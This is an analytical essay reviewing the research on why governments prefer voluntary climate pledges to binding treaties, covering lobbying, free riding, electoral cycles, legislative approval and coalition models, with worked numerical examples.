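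Few studies test whether industry lobbying delays ratification. *Kyoto protocol cooperation* (Fredriksson, Neumayer and Ujhelyi, 2007) analysed when 170 countries ratified the Kyoto Protocol and found that more lobbying by environmental groups made ratification more likely. It studied campaigners, so it provides little evidence about the effect of industry. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, a set of country studies, found that opponents of ratification had more success where power was divided among several institutions. In Canada, provincial governments fought to protect local industries, but the country ratified the protocol anyway and later withdrew.

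There is better evidence that governments use targets to postpone costs. Almost a quarter of the governments covered by NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies* had raised their targets without first adopting enough policy. Oil- and gas-producing countries were among the most likely to raise their targets with little effect. We would expect this pattern if governments wanted credit for a promise and hoped to avoid a fight with the industry. But it could also come from governments that meant to keep their promises and then found it too hard.

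Campaigners often point to the number of industry delegates at climate talks. Nearly one in six participants at COP29, the 2024 UN climate conference, did not disclose an affiliation, according to Transparency International's *Fossil fuel interests are undermining UN climate negotiations*. Such figures show who had access to the talks, but not what governments would have agreed to without industry delegates. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) describes deliberate obstruction as an important, but not the only, explanation for limited climate action.

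### Whether firms oppose the legal form or the substance

Premise 2 is about binding rules, but most of this evidence is about costly ones. To tell whether firms object to the legal form itself, we would need to compare their responses to the same obligations in a treaty and in a declaration.

Trade agreements come closest to a test of this explanation, because they are binding treaties and usually have formal procedures for settling disputes. *Lobbying for Globalisation* (Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti, 2025) used American lobbying reports to identify which firms lobbied on each US free trade agreement and which side they took. In more than 99% of cases, the firms supported ratification. In 2016, 276 firms filed 1,041 reports in support of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that never reached a vote in Congress.

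Firms have no general objection to binding treaties. The trade results also fit Olson's theory, with the concentrated interest on the side of the treaty. The large multinationals that lobby have the most to gain, and Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues argue that smaller firms on the same side free ride on them. Small domestic firms tend to lose from trade agreements, but each has too little at stake to fight them.

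Firms also fight formally weak commitments. Fossil fuel companies lobby against the Paris Agreement even though it has no penalties. One expert interviewed by the German broadcaster DW said they do so because it "would severely curtail their profits". If so, those companies care about what the agreement may lead to.

Legal form may still matter to firms indirectly. In the invented example, a pledge with an even chance of being kept costs each firm about a third as much as an immediate rule, partly because a later government may drop it. A treaty is harder to drop. Firms therefore have reason to prefer a voluntary pledge if they will lose from the rule and a treaty if they will gain.

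Governments negotiating a United Nations treaty on business and human rights already have a voluntary text, the UN Guiding Principles of 2011. Major business associations endorsed those principles but have opposed a treaty. In October 2025, 63 states met for an eleventh round of negotiations, which ended without a treaty, as Sudhoff (2025) reports in *UN Treaty*. Campaigners blame corporate lobbying. In a report described in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Shaping the rules*, Friends of the Earth International accuses companies of gaining privileged access to the talks. The associations seem to object to the treaty's binding form, but the proposed treaty would also add duties that the principles lack, and they may be objecting to those.

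### Firms that want binding rules

Industry is seldom united. Firms that emit a lot of carbon or depend on fossil fuels are more likely than others to lobby against climate policy, according to HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a summary of research by Leippold, Sautner and Yu. But a firm that can meet a standard cheaply may want governments to impose it on everyone. *Going green for gold*, a University of Illinois dissertation, argues that firms with an advantage in green production support environmental treaties because the rules keep competitors out of the market. Since only firms that can comply get this benefit, they also have a reason to campaign rather than free ride.

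Other firms want a single rule in place of conflicting national ones, and those that sell in many countries may prefer a treaty even if it is somewhat stricter than the average national law. DuPont, a leading maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, came to support international controls on them, but tobacco and infant formula companies fought international rules on their products. AI companies have lobbied both for and against regulation.

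Some of the benefits are also more concentrated than premise 3 implies. Schwander and Fischer describe climate politics as a conflict among people harmed by climate change, people harmed by climate policy and people who profit from the policy. The renewable energy industry employed 12.7 million people worldwide in 2021, and these workers and their employers have an immediate interest in stricter rules. Owners of coastal property also have a direct stake. Where such groups are strong, Wilson's typology would predict a contest between organised interests, and a government might lose more support by making a weak pledge than by joining a treaty.

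### Domestic conflict or free riding between countries

According to premises 2 and 3, commitments are weak because of conflict within a country. The traditional explanation is that countries free ride on one another. If a country receives only a fifth of the benefit of its own rule, the $11.6 billion benefit in the example shrinks to $2.3 billion, far below the $10 billion cost. Its government would then refuse to act alone even if no firm lobbied and no election were due.

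In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged the view that free riding drives climate policy. If it did, they argued, governments would act when others acted and would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. After reviewing statistical data, archives and interviews with officials, they concluded that governments adopt climate policies whatever other countries do, with or without such a treaty. They also argued that much of the evidence cited for free riding fits equally well with conflict between domestic winners and losers.

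Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action make neither prediction, so the tests cannot show whether those models are right. For example, suppose each tonne of emissions a country cuts is worth $10 to that country and $50 to the world, and that the first tonne costs $1 to cut, the second $2, and so on. Without any treaty, the country will cut 10 tonnes whatever other countries do, although cutting 50 would be best for the world. The country is free riding, yet it behaves just as Aklin and Mildenberger found that governments do.

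The reply is right about the logic, but it does not show that free riding explains real policy. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) answered it in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to know how much each government would have done if it had cared about the whole world's benefit, and nobody observes that.

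More recent work has not settled the question of free riding either. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* found that for every tonne the United States had pledged to cut, the rest of the world had pledged between 2.5 and 10.8 tonnes. This may be only weak evidence against free riding, because the rest of the world also emits roughly eight times as much as the United States. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten major emitting countries and found that a foreign pledge raised public support for climate action only when it was unconditional. If people simply wanted to free ride, an unconditional pledge should have made them less willing to act. In a model by Justin Melnick, a political scientist at New York University, action by other countries tempts a government to do less but also gives it reason to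 think green policies are worthwhile. The two effects can cancel out, so a government that does not react to others may still be free riding.

Lobbying and free riding can both weaken the same commitment, so the political explanation can hold even if Aklin and Mildenberger are wrong. The two explanations lead to different predictions about rules whose benefits stay mostly at home. A government cannot rely on other countries to provide those benefits, so free riding does not explain why it would still prefer a voluntary pledge.

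## Do elections shorten governments' horizons?

Premise 4 is that leaders give most weight to what happens before the next election. This would explain why a government might prefer a voluntary pledge even when its own country would get most of the benefits of a binding rule.

The idea that elections shorten governments' horizons combines two claims. The first is that leaders act differently when an election is near. The second is that voters neglect the future, so leaders gain nothing by protecting it. Either could be true without the other. Voters may care a great deal about the future but be unable to tell which leaders protect it.

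Most of the evidence on leaders comes from the electoral calendar, and it is more useful for studying early costs than late benefits. A harm 30 years away falls after the next election whether that election is three months or four years off, so a leader who ignores it will probably ignore it throughout the term. But voters may forget a painful decision if the election is far enough away. We would therefore expect leaders who fear the costs of a treaty to accept it early in a term.

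### When governments ratify treaties

Cazals and Sauquet (2013), in *When does cooperation win and why?*, tested this prediction on 48 global environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1976 and 1999. They studied 23 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and 75 developing countries, during the years when these countries held competitive elections. For each treaty, they counted the days until a country ratified, then compared the ratification rate around elections with the rate in the rest of the term. They let the pattern over time differ by treaty and adjusted for income, trade, the level of democracy and lasting differences between countries.

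Researchers expected OECD governments to wait until after an election to ratify treaties, because treaties impose costs on industry. They expected developing countries to ratify beforehand, because many treaties impose fewer obligations on them and bring them money or goodwill. Under the Kyoto Protocol, for example, developing countries that ratified could host projects that earned emission credits for rich countries.

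| Time of ratification | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| 7–12 months before an election | 15% higher | 8% higher |
| Last 6 months before an election | 9% higher | 36% higher |
| First 6 months after an election | 1% higher | 12% lower |
| 7–12 months after an election | 31% higher | 13% lower |

Only the 31% and 36% increases are statistically significant. They are increases in the rate of ratification, so a 10% chance of ratifying a treaty in any half-year would rise to about 13%. Both estimates are imprecise. Given its standard error, the OECD estimate is consistent with an increase of anywhere from 3% to 66%.

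The results for developing countries fit the idea that leaders favour quick rewards. They also suggest that a treaty's binding form does not deter leaders before an election if joining brings benefits soon enough. But Cazals and Sauquet did not measure what each country gained or lost from each treaty. They inferred it from whether the country was rich or poor, and their 48 treaties range from the UN climate convention to standards for training seafarers.

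The results for OECD countries are weaker. The increase over the whole year after an election was 17%, which was not statistically significant. Cazals and Sauquet attribute this to the time new governments need to organise themselves. That is plausible, but if governments were postponing treaties, they should also have ratified fewer before elections. The table instead shows an OECD rate slightly above normal throughout the year before an election, and the difference between the last six months before an election and the second six months after it could easily be due to chance.

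Cazals and Sauquet published a revised version in 2015, covering 41 treaties and 99 countries. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022) report in *The Participation Dilemma*, a survey of research on ratification, that this version found the same general pattern. They warn that the results may not hold for the 2020s, because the data end in 1999 and public concern about the environment has changed since.

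A master's thesis by Werth (2020), *Electoral Cycles and Environmental Cooperation*, repeated the analysis for 36 OECD countries with records up to 2017, covering almost 7,000 ratifications compared with 514 in the 2015 test on developed countries. The post-election increase was smaller, at about 6%, and only weakly significant. Werth included more kinds of agreement and divided the electoral term differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the larger sample gives little reason to think the effect is big.

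The studies also disagree about which governments ratify after elections. Cazals and Sauquet found that in OECD countries, the rate of ratification was about 60% lower during a new party's first six months in power. Parties that stayed in power accounted for the later increase. Because those parties could have ratified before the election, Cazals and Sauquet concluded that they had deliberately waited.

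Werth also accounted for how much of each party's manifesto was about protecting the environment. In roughly the first seven months after an election, the odds of ratification were more than a quarter higher than just before it if a greener party had replaced the old government, and about a third lower if the new party was no greener. Schulze (2014), in *Do parties matter for international environmental cooperation?*, likewise found that the environmentalism of governing parties affected whether 21 OECD countries ratified 64 treaties, while their left-right position did not. If greener winners explain the increase, elections affect ratification by changing who governs, as in Battaglini and Harstad's model, and leaders' horizons may matter little.

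These studies all examine when states accept binding treaties, and a leader who delays ratification for nine months still ends up with a binding treaty. The studies do not show whether governments prefer voluntary commitments, because none recorded what else a government could have signed.

Treaty signatures offer a rough check on the other half of the political explanation. A signature without ratification resembles a voluntary commitment, so leaders who want credit from voters should sign shortly before elections. In Werth's counts, election dates made little or no difference to when countries signed multilateral treaties. This is unsurprising, since most countries sign together at a conference whose date no single government controls. Two governments can choose when to sign a bilateral treaty, yet signatures of these fell as elections approached and rose afterwards. The counts don't control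 for other influences, but they show no sign that leaders rushed to sign treaties for credit before elections.

### What governments do before an election

Domestic policy allows a closer comparison between demanding and undemanding measures. In *Policy Characteristics, Electoral Cycles, and the Partisan Politics of Climate Change*, Schulze (2021) studied the climate policies of 29 democracies between 1990 and 2016. As elections approached, governments adopted more "soft" policies, such as subsidies, research grants and information campaigns. They adopted "hard" policies, such as taxes and regulations, at a fairly steady rate throughout the term.

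The increase in soft policies supports the idea that leaders seek easy political credit before an election. The steady rate of hard policies is harder to reconcile with premise 4, because leaders who feared the costs would have adopted fewer of them near elections. Left-wing governments produced more hard policies than other governments, especially before elections, so some leaders seem to think that demanding climate policy wins votes. Soft and hard policies also correspond only loosely to pledges and treaties, because "soft" here means that a policy imposes few costs, whatever its legal form. A subsidy, for example, may rest on a binding law.

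Elections can also slow negotiations. In 2013, the Irish presidency of the European Union's Council of Ministers postponed talks on car emission limits until after the German election. Ministers adopted the limits soon after Angela Merkel won. Kleine and Minaudier (2019), in *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty*, examined 14,396 proposals for EU laws between 1976 and 2006 to see whether this was part of a wider pattern.

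Kleine and Minaudier compared the 60 days before national elections with other times. For a newly introduced proposal, the odds of adoption were 59% lower when one of the five largest member states faced a close election, and 33% lower when a smaller state did. Elections that were not close reduced the odds by 25% to 28%. The effect was weaker for older proposals, but a proposal that had been under discussion for 100 days still had 36% lower odds of adoption before a close election in a large state. They also allowed for August, when little happens in Brussels and German parties are often campaigning for a September vote.

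This is stronger evidence of an electoral effect than the ratification studies provide, and it concerns binding rules. But nearly all EU proposals eventually become law, so the elections delayed decisions but seldom prevented them. Kleine and Minaudier also explain the delay without appealing to short horizons. They argue that candidates in a close race keep their positions vague and avoid decisions abroad that might contradict what they say at home. A declaration also commits a leader to a public position, so a close election might delay voluntary commitments too, whereas the political explanation predicts that leaders will hurry to sign them.

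A pending election may also affect what an agreement requires. Kleine and Minaudier cite research by Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway, which found that democratic governments close to an election received International Monetary Fund loans with less stringent labour conditions than governments whose elections were further away. A leader who can plausibly claim that voters would reject a harsh deal may get a milder one. The election would then make a binding agreement less demanding, but not voluntary.

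### Whether voters reward prevention

Leaders have little reason to look beyond the next election if voters don't reward them for it. The best-known evidence comes from American disaster policy. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on natural disasters, government spending and election returns. They found that voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

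A leader would need an extremely short horizon to refuse a return that high. Spending $1 to save $15 is worthwhile for any leader who gives the later benefit a weight, w, above 0.07. If the $15 of savings came evenly over 30 years, about $2 would arrive within four years, so even a leader who ignored everything after the next election would gain by spending the dollar. Real disasters are less evenly spread, and many leaders would face the voters before the investment had prevented anything. Still, timing seems to be only part of the problem. Another part is that voters can see a relief cheque but not the flood damage that a stronger levee prevented.

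Surveys give a very different picture of what voters want. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. When they asked the 2021 sample whether the government should prioritise disaster prevention or relief, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Prevention had majority support even among Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government. After reading that extra spending might require higher taxes, about 29% of respondents wanted "much more" spending on prevention, 7 percentage points more than wanted the same for relief.

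Gilens and colleagues also tested whether these opinions would hold up against opposing arguments. They gave respondents nine reasons to prioritise prevention and ten reasons to prioritise relief, in random order. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for prioritising prevention averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it, and 0.72 among those who had read both sets. The figures for relief were 0.61 and 0.55. Support for prevention fell slightly more, but remained well above support for relief.

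In an earlier survey, Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino (2021) asked Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. Bechtel and Mannino wrote of "mass opposition" to long-term investment in preparedness, but Gilens and colleagues read the same answers as mass support, because the American government spends two to fifteen times as much on relief as on prevention. An almost even split could also come from respondents with no firm view.

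The survey also asked about a dam that would prevent $20 million of damage if a flood occurred. More than 60% of respondents were willing to spend between $2 million and $14 million on it. People who refused were not necessarily short-sighted. If a flood had a 50% chance of happening, the dam would save $10 million on average, so it would not be worth $14 million.

### Why votes and surveys disagree

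Healy and Malhotra measured whether extra spending won extra votes, while Gilens and colleagues asked people what they wanted. Both results can be right if voters like prevention but seldom learn who paid for it. Relief follows an event already in the news, and the people who receive it know they have, whereas preparedness spending often goes unreported.

Suppose that among 1,000 voters, 500 hear about a government's relief spending and 20 hear about its prevention spending. If one in ten of those who hear about relief changes their vote, the government gains 50 votes. If prevention is twice as persuasive, the government gains 4 votes from it. An analysis of election returns might detect no reward for prevention, even though it persuaded a larger share of the voters who heard about it.

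Surveys remove this obstacle by giving people information they would otherwise have to find themselves. Gilens and colleagues explained the difference between prevention and relief, described a hypothetical governor's spending record, and then asked people to judge the governor. Respondents rewarded prevention more than relief. This shows how voters might react to a record they knew about, but they probably react differently to most real records.

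Votes on specific projects are a fairer test because voters can see on the ballot what they are deciding. Gilens and colleagues found that American ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as other measures. This is good evidence against widespread hostility to prevention, but it doesn't show that politicians win votes by proposing it. A study of an American city that flooded shortly before a mayoral election found that residents' opposition to the mayor was related to how well prepared they thought their neighbourhoods were. A flood may make people notice preparedness, but by then it is too late for the leader to invest in it.

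Surveys have their own weakness, because respondents can favour prevention without having to pay for it. People accept a warning that taxes might rise more easily than an actual tax bill, and Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that opposition to climate policies can be strong when people notice the personal cost. Many respondents may also have been thinking of the next hurricane or epidemic, which could come within a year, so their support for prevention does not necessarily show that they care about the world in 30 years.

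Politicians may also misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Leaders who believe this will act as if voters were short-sighted and will have little reason to publicise any prevention they do pay for. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short says that officials who expect voters to punish spending on prevention "are wrong". He adds that the spending should not be wasteful, the project should have support from both parties and officials should explain it. The election returns are consistent with voters not punishing this spending, but a leader also needs a reason to choose prevention over something that does win votes.

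There is therefore a fairly strong case that voters fail to reward leaders for protecting the future, though the case that voters neglect the future is weak. Premise 4 depends only on the first claim. It is less clear that this favours voluntary commitments over treaties, because signing either a declaration or a treaty at an international ceremony attracts more attention than a drainage budget does.

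### How a short horizon can favour a binding treaty

A short horizon may give a leader a reason to choose a binding treaty. Many people want to start saving next year but not this year, and feel the same way when next year comes. A government may likewise want its successor to make a sacrifice it would refuse to make itself.

Suppose cutting emissions in the next term would cost a country 10 and bring it a benefit of 14 in the term after that. Each government gives full weight to its own term and half weight to everything later. The present government therefore values the cost at 5 and the benefit at 7, so it would like the next government to make the cut. Once the next term begins, the new government gives the cost its full weight of 10 but still values the benefit at 7, so it decides not to cut, even if the same leader is still in office.

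A voluntary pledge with no penalty would be worth nothing to the present government, because the next government would break it. A treaty with a sanction of more than 3 would make the next government comply, and the present government would value that at 2. But if the treaty required the same cut immediately, the present government would count that as a loss of 3 and refuse to sign.

In Harstad and Kessler's model, the governments of many countries decide whether to join a treaty and whether to comply with it, and their wish to bind their successors increases the number that join. By this argument, leaders like those described in premise 4 would choose binding treaties over voluntary commitments, at least when the obligations start later. In 1997, for example, governments agreed on Kyoto targets for 2008 to 2012.

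The argument works less well for leaders who care little about the future. If each government in the example gave later terms a tenth of their full weight, the present government would value the treaty at only 0.4, and the sanction would have to exceed 8.6 to make the next government comply. A leader who gave later terms no weight would gain nothing from binding a successor. Firms may also start lobbying long before the obligations begin. A modest fight over ratification could outweigh a gain of 2, and would almost certainly outweigh a gain of 0.4. Finally, a successor may leave the treaty, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol.

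### Leaders with less to fear from voters

If elections shorten horizons, leaders who don't face another election should be more willing to accept costs now for benefits later. Term limits provide one way to test this. In *How Elections Matter* (2006), the economists John List and Daniel Sturm compared American governors who could stand again with those barred by term limits. Governors who could stand again spent more on the environment than term-limited governors in states where many people belonged to environmental groups, and less in states where few people did.

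Elections evidently influenced these governors, but the direction of the influence depended on the voters. Premise 4 predicts that leaders become more responsible once they no longer need votes, and that was true only in states with few environmental voters. The study measured state spending, so applying its findings to presidents and treaties requires some caution.

Research on petrol taxes gives the premise better support, because these taxes impose an immediate cost on drivers while much of the climate benefit comes later. Jared Finnegan's *Changing Prices in a Changing Climate* (2023) found that rich democracies raised these taxes more when governments faced weaker electoral competition. A government with a comfortable lead can annoy some of its voters and still expect to win. Longer terms might also help by giving voters time to get used to a new cost, but a harm 30 years away would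 be beyond a leader's horizon whether the term lasted four years or six.

Bellelli and colleagues report that democracies ratified more environmental treaties in every study they reviewed that took account of democracy. This counts against the idea that elections are the main obstacle to binding treaties. If they were, governments without competitive elections should be the most willing to join. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of horizons. An autocrat who fears a coup may have an even shorter horizon than a president who fears an election, and may also care little about a treaty's public benefits, however soon they arrive.

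Differences among democracies are harder to interpret. Bellelli and colleagues cite a study of 75 democracies and 250 treaties between 1973 and 2002, in which presidential systems with majoritarian voting ratified more environmental treaties than parliamentary systems with proportional voting. Another study, which included treaties on other subjects, had contrasting results.

Most of this research counts ratifications or domestic policies, so it provides little evidence about the form of commitment that governments choose. *Agreement design and political ideology* examines form more directly, using 111 international environmental agreements since 1975. Agreements were more likely to contain "hard law", meaning more legalised provisions, when left-leaning democracies helped to negotiate them. The paper attributes this partly to left-wing governments worrying less about losing sovereignty.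 All these governments faced elections, so a short electoral horizon alone cannot explain the difference between them.

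## Other explanations: legislatures, uncertainty and weak enforcement

A leader who cared as much about the distant future as about the next election might still choose a pledge over a treaty. The legislature might reject the treaty, the government might know too little to set rules for decades ahead, or other countries might stay out or cheat. Each of these explanations fits many of the same cases as the electoral one, so the evidence that can distinguish them comes from cases where their predictions differ.

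### When the legislature stands in the way

In the United States, just over a third of the senators present can block a treaty. Executive agreements avoid that vote, but most legal commentators think that an executive agreement not based on a statute or earlier treaty must stay within the president's own powers, such as recognising a foreign government. Bradley and colleagues explain, however, that the executive branch maintains it can make nonbinding agreements on practically any topic. A nonbinding agreement may therefore be the only kind that a president facing a hostile Congress can make on emissions or nuclear technology.

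Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a "two-level game" in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and, at the same time, with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. A government's "win-set" is the range of agreements that would win approval at home. Two governments can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap, and a stricter approval rule makes a win-set smaller.

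Suppose a treaty requiring an emissions cut of x% would get 100 − 3x votes in a full Senate. A simple majority would approve cuts of up to 16%, but the two-thirds majority that treaties need would approve cuts of only up to 11%. If foreign governments insist on at least 14%, the treaty will get at most 58 votes and fail.

In this position, a pledge may be the best choice even for future generations. If a treaty would be worth 10 to the public but has a one-in-five chance of approval, its expected value is 2. A pledge worth 4 that needs no vote is better, and stays better until the treaty's chance of approval reaches 40%. (The leader could try for the treaty first and fall back on the pledge, but a public defeat might make foreign partners doubt the pledge as well.)

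In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. When a House committee asked Obama's Secretary of State, John Kerry, why the deal was not a treaty, he said he had spent years trying to get treaties through the Senate and "you can't pass a treaty anymore". *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* (Groves 2015) replied that this was mere expedience and did not justify avoiding the Senate's scrutiny. Kerry was also exaggerating, since the Senate approved 19 treaties under Obama, according to Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. But that number doesn't show how the Senate would have treated one as divisive as the Iran deal.

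Because the Iran deal was nonbinding, Obama needed fewer votes. A treaty would have required 67 votes in favour if all 100 senators voted. Instead, Congress had 60 days to review the deal and could pass a resolution against it, according to USIP's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal*. Obama could veto that resolution, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The support of 34 senators was therefore enough to save the deal, even though majorities in both houses opposed it.

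Obama also needed the legal power to carry out his commitments. Congress had already allowed the president to waive the sanctions on Iran in the national interest, and the administration used that power. It also relied on existing statutes to regulate emissions after making its pledge under the Paris Agreement. If a nonbinding agreement had required new laws or new money, Obama would have needed Congress to approve them. Relying on presidential powers also made the Iran deal easier for Donald Trump to abandon in 2018.

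Officials interviewed by Bradley and colleagues gave more routine reasons for avoiding binding agreements. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said that most of its agreements with foreign partners were nonbinding, usually because the agency had no dedicated funding or mandate from Congress. If its funding was cut, she said, "we aren't bound to carry it out". An official at the Federal Trade Commission said that the State Department could clear a nonbinding text by email, perhaps after asking the agency to change "shall" to "intend to". An agency needs the department's permission even to start negotiating a binding agreement.

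Foreign partners often have the same difficulty. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission official said that agencies in Canada, Australia and India could not sign binding agreements themselves, and that sending an agreement to a higher level of government could take years.

None of these reasons involves voters, but the officials don't stand for election, and much of their work is too technical to interest the public. A president choosing the form of a major agreement may have other motives. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, suggests another bureaucratic motive: negotiators with more independence may prefer informal arrangements because these let them keep it.

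The US Senate's two-thirds rule can't explain why other countries have also moved toward nonbinding agreements. Mexico's respondent told Bradley and colleagues that 70% of the agreements now reaching the foreign ministry for review were nonbinding, and Canada's respondent reported hundreds of new nonbinding agreements a year. Germany's foreign office has said it now uses joint declarations for matters that would once have required a treaty. Respondents attributed the shift to speed, flexibility, confidentiality and closer cooperation between regulators.

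A broader version of the legislative explanation could still apply abroad. Hathaway argues that governments have a stronger incentive to make nonbinding agreements when binding ones are harder to make. If so, countries with the most demanding approval procedures should rely most on nonbinding agreements, but the survey answers are too rough to test this.

Under the legislative explanation, the form of an agreement depends on the approval rule and the number of friendly legislators. A president with enough votes should choose a treaty even just before an election, and a president without them should avoid one even after winning a final term. Obama could not stand again when he made the Iran deal and the Paris pledge in 2015. Premise 4 predicts that he would be more willing to accept binding rules, but he avoided them, as the legislative explanation predicts. These are only two agreements,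 and Obama may also have worried about his party's next candidate.

### Speed, learning and flexibility

States may also choose a nonbinding agreement because it suits the problem. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argued that a treaty makes a promise more credible by staking a country's reputation on it. An informal agreement is less visible and more ambiguous, which lets governments act quickly and quietly, avoid ratification, and change or abandon the agreement later. Informal agreements can still deal with the most serious matters, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

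In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal defined "hard" law as precise, binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, can interpret and apply. States can soften an agreement by weakening any of these features. They argued that soft law is easier to negotiate, intrudes less on sovereignty and helps governments deal with uncertainty. Their definition of soft law covers more than voluntary commitments, because it also includes vague treaties with no court.

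Suppose governments must choose between two safety rules for a new technology. Each rule is equally likely to be right, and after a year governments will know which one is. The right rule brings a benefit of 10 a year and the wrong one a loss of 4, so a rule chosen today is worth 3 a year on average.

| Arrangement | First year | Next nine years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty that fixes one rule for ten years | 3 | 27 | 30 |
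| Pledge that is half as effective but can change after a year | 1.5 | 45 | 46.5 |
| Treaty that can change after a year | 3 | 90 | 93 |

The pledge is a better choice than the rigid treaty even though it is only half as effective, but a treaty with a working review clause is better than both. Uncertainty therefore favours voluntary commitments only when treaties are hard to revise. They often are, because an amendment may itself need ratification, so the case for flexibility depends partly on the legislature.

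Governments can also combine binding and nonbinding agreements. A US Defense Department official described signing a binding agreement on matters such as liability and property rights, then adding nonbinding annexes for particular programmes.

Governments sometimes use a nonbinding agreement to find out whether they can trust a partner. The US Justice Department's antitrust division tends to sign nonbinding memoranda with countries such as China, India and Russia, and one of its officials called these "trust-building exercises" that might lead to a binding agreement. The division had sought binding agreements in its early years, when it was trying to spread the American approach to antitrust law, but it later became more cautious.

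This explanation predicts that governments will replace pledges with binding rules as they learn more and come to trust one another, whereas the electoral explanation predicts no such change while firms face the same costs. The electoral explanation also does not easily explain why governments use pledges for new problems that no organised industry yet cares about.

According to Vabulas (2014), states use informal intergovernmental bodies alongside formal organisations when they are unsure about one another's preferences, and in place of formal organisations when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. A government may want weak enforcement because mistakes are likely, or because it expects to break its promise.

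### More members or deeper cuts

A voluntary commitment may also do more good than a treaty because more countries will join it. Suppose a binding treaty covers 15% of the world's emissions and cuts them by 10%, which reduces global emissions by 1.5%. Suppose voluntary pledges cover 95% of emissions and cut them by only 3%, which reduces global emissions by 2.85%. In this example, the pledges achieve more than the treaty if they cut the emissions they cover by more than about 1.6%.

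Pledged cuts have to be additional, meaning that they would not have happened anyway. If the pledging countries would have cut emissions by 2% without pledging, their pledges reduce the world total by only 0.95%, and the treaty reduces emissions more as long as its own cuts are additional. The treaty also does so if it can expand to cover more than 28.5% of world emissions while still cutting those emissions by 10%. The argument for pledges therefore depends on large emitters refusing to join a treaty, and a government that dislikes binding rules has a reason to exaggerate that risk.

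Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, modelled how the negotiating procedure affects this trade-off. In his model, each country proposes its own contribution and the parties then accept or reject the whole set, as in the Paris talks. A country gives some weight to the others' interests, because too small a pledge could lead them to reject the set and delay the agreement. But it gives those interests less weight than it would if the countries were trading concessions, as they did in negotiating the Kyoto Protocol.

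*Pledge-and-Review Bargaining: From Kyoto to Paris* (Harstad 2020) compares pledge-and-review with Kyoto-style bargaining in a model where countries also invest in renewable energy. With the same members, pledge-and-review produces smaller emissions cuts, less investment and lower welfare. But when countries can choose whether to take part, its lighter demands attract more members, and total cuts and investment are larger. Kyoto's targets bound 37 countries, while nearly every country contributes to the Paris Agreement.

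Even in this model, pledge-and-review has the advantage only when many countries might join but few are certain to. Harstad argues that conditions moved in this direction between the 1990s and the 2010s. Emerging economies had become important potential members, while seven countries that had signed the Kyoto Protocol said they would not contribute to its second period.

The model also offers an explanation for the difference in legal form. Countries have little reason to cheat on modest pledges, whereas deeper cuts may need legal force to make them politically harder to break. The Paris pledges could then be voluntary because they are modest, and making them binding without changing their content might achieve little. Harstad notes that a model based on re-election concerns can also explain wide participation and weak enforcement, but not why governments changed the procedure.

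Eichner and Schopf (2021), in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion about which procedure is better. They found that in a large set of cases the Kyoto procedure attracted fewer members than pledge and review but left every country at least as well off and some better off. So the models show that a far-sighted government might reasonably choose pledges, but they don't show that pledges were the right choice for the climate.

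### Why countries stay outside a treaty

Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an environmental treaty. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a worked example of Barrett's model with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 10 to every country. Cutting q units costs a country 0.125q², so each further unit costs more than the last. Without a treaty, each country cuts 40 units and gets a net benefit of 3,800. Countries that sign a treaty choose the cuts that are best for the members as a group.

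If two countries sign, each gets 4,000, but the countries outside get 4,600 because they enjoy the cleaner air without making the extra cuts. A third country would get 4,600 whether it joined or not, so it may as well join. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. The ten countries' total benefit rises from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

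This example can also show how weaker demands attract members. As a rough version of pledge-and-review, suppose each member gives the other members' benefits a quarter of the weight it gives its own.

| Agreement | Members | Cut by each member | Cut by all ten countries | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | None | 400 | 38,000 |
| Members give one another full weight | 3 | 120 | 640 | 57,200 |
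| Members give one another quarter weight | 9 | 120 | 1,120 | 95,600 |
| All ten cooperate fully (not stable) | 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 200,000 |

The weaker agreement does better here because it attracts nine countries. If all ten would join either agreement, the weaker one would cut pollution by only 1,300 units, compared with 4,000 for the stronger one.

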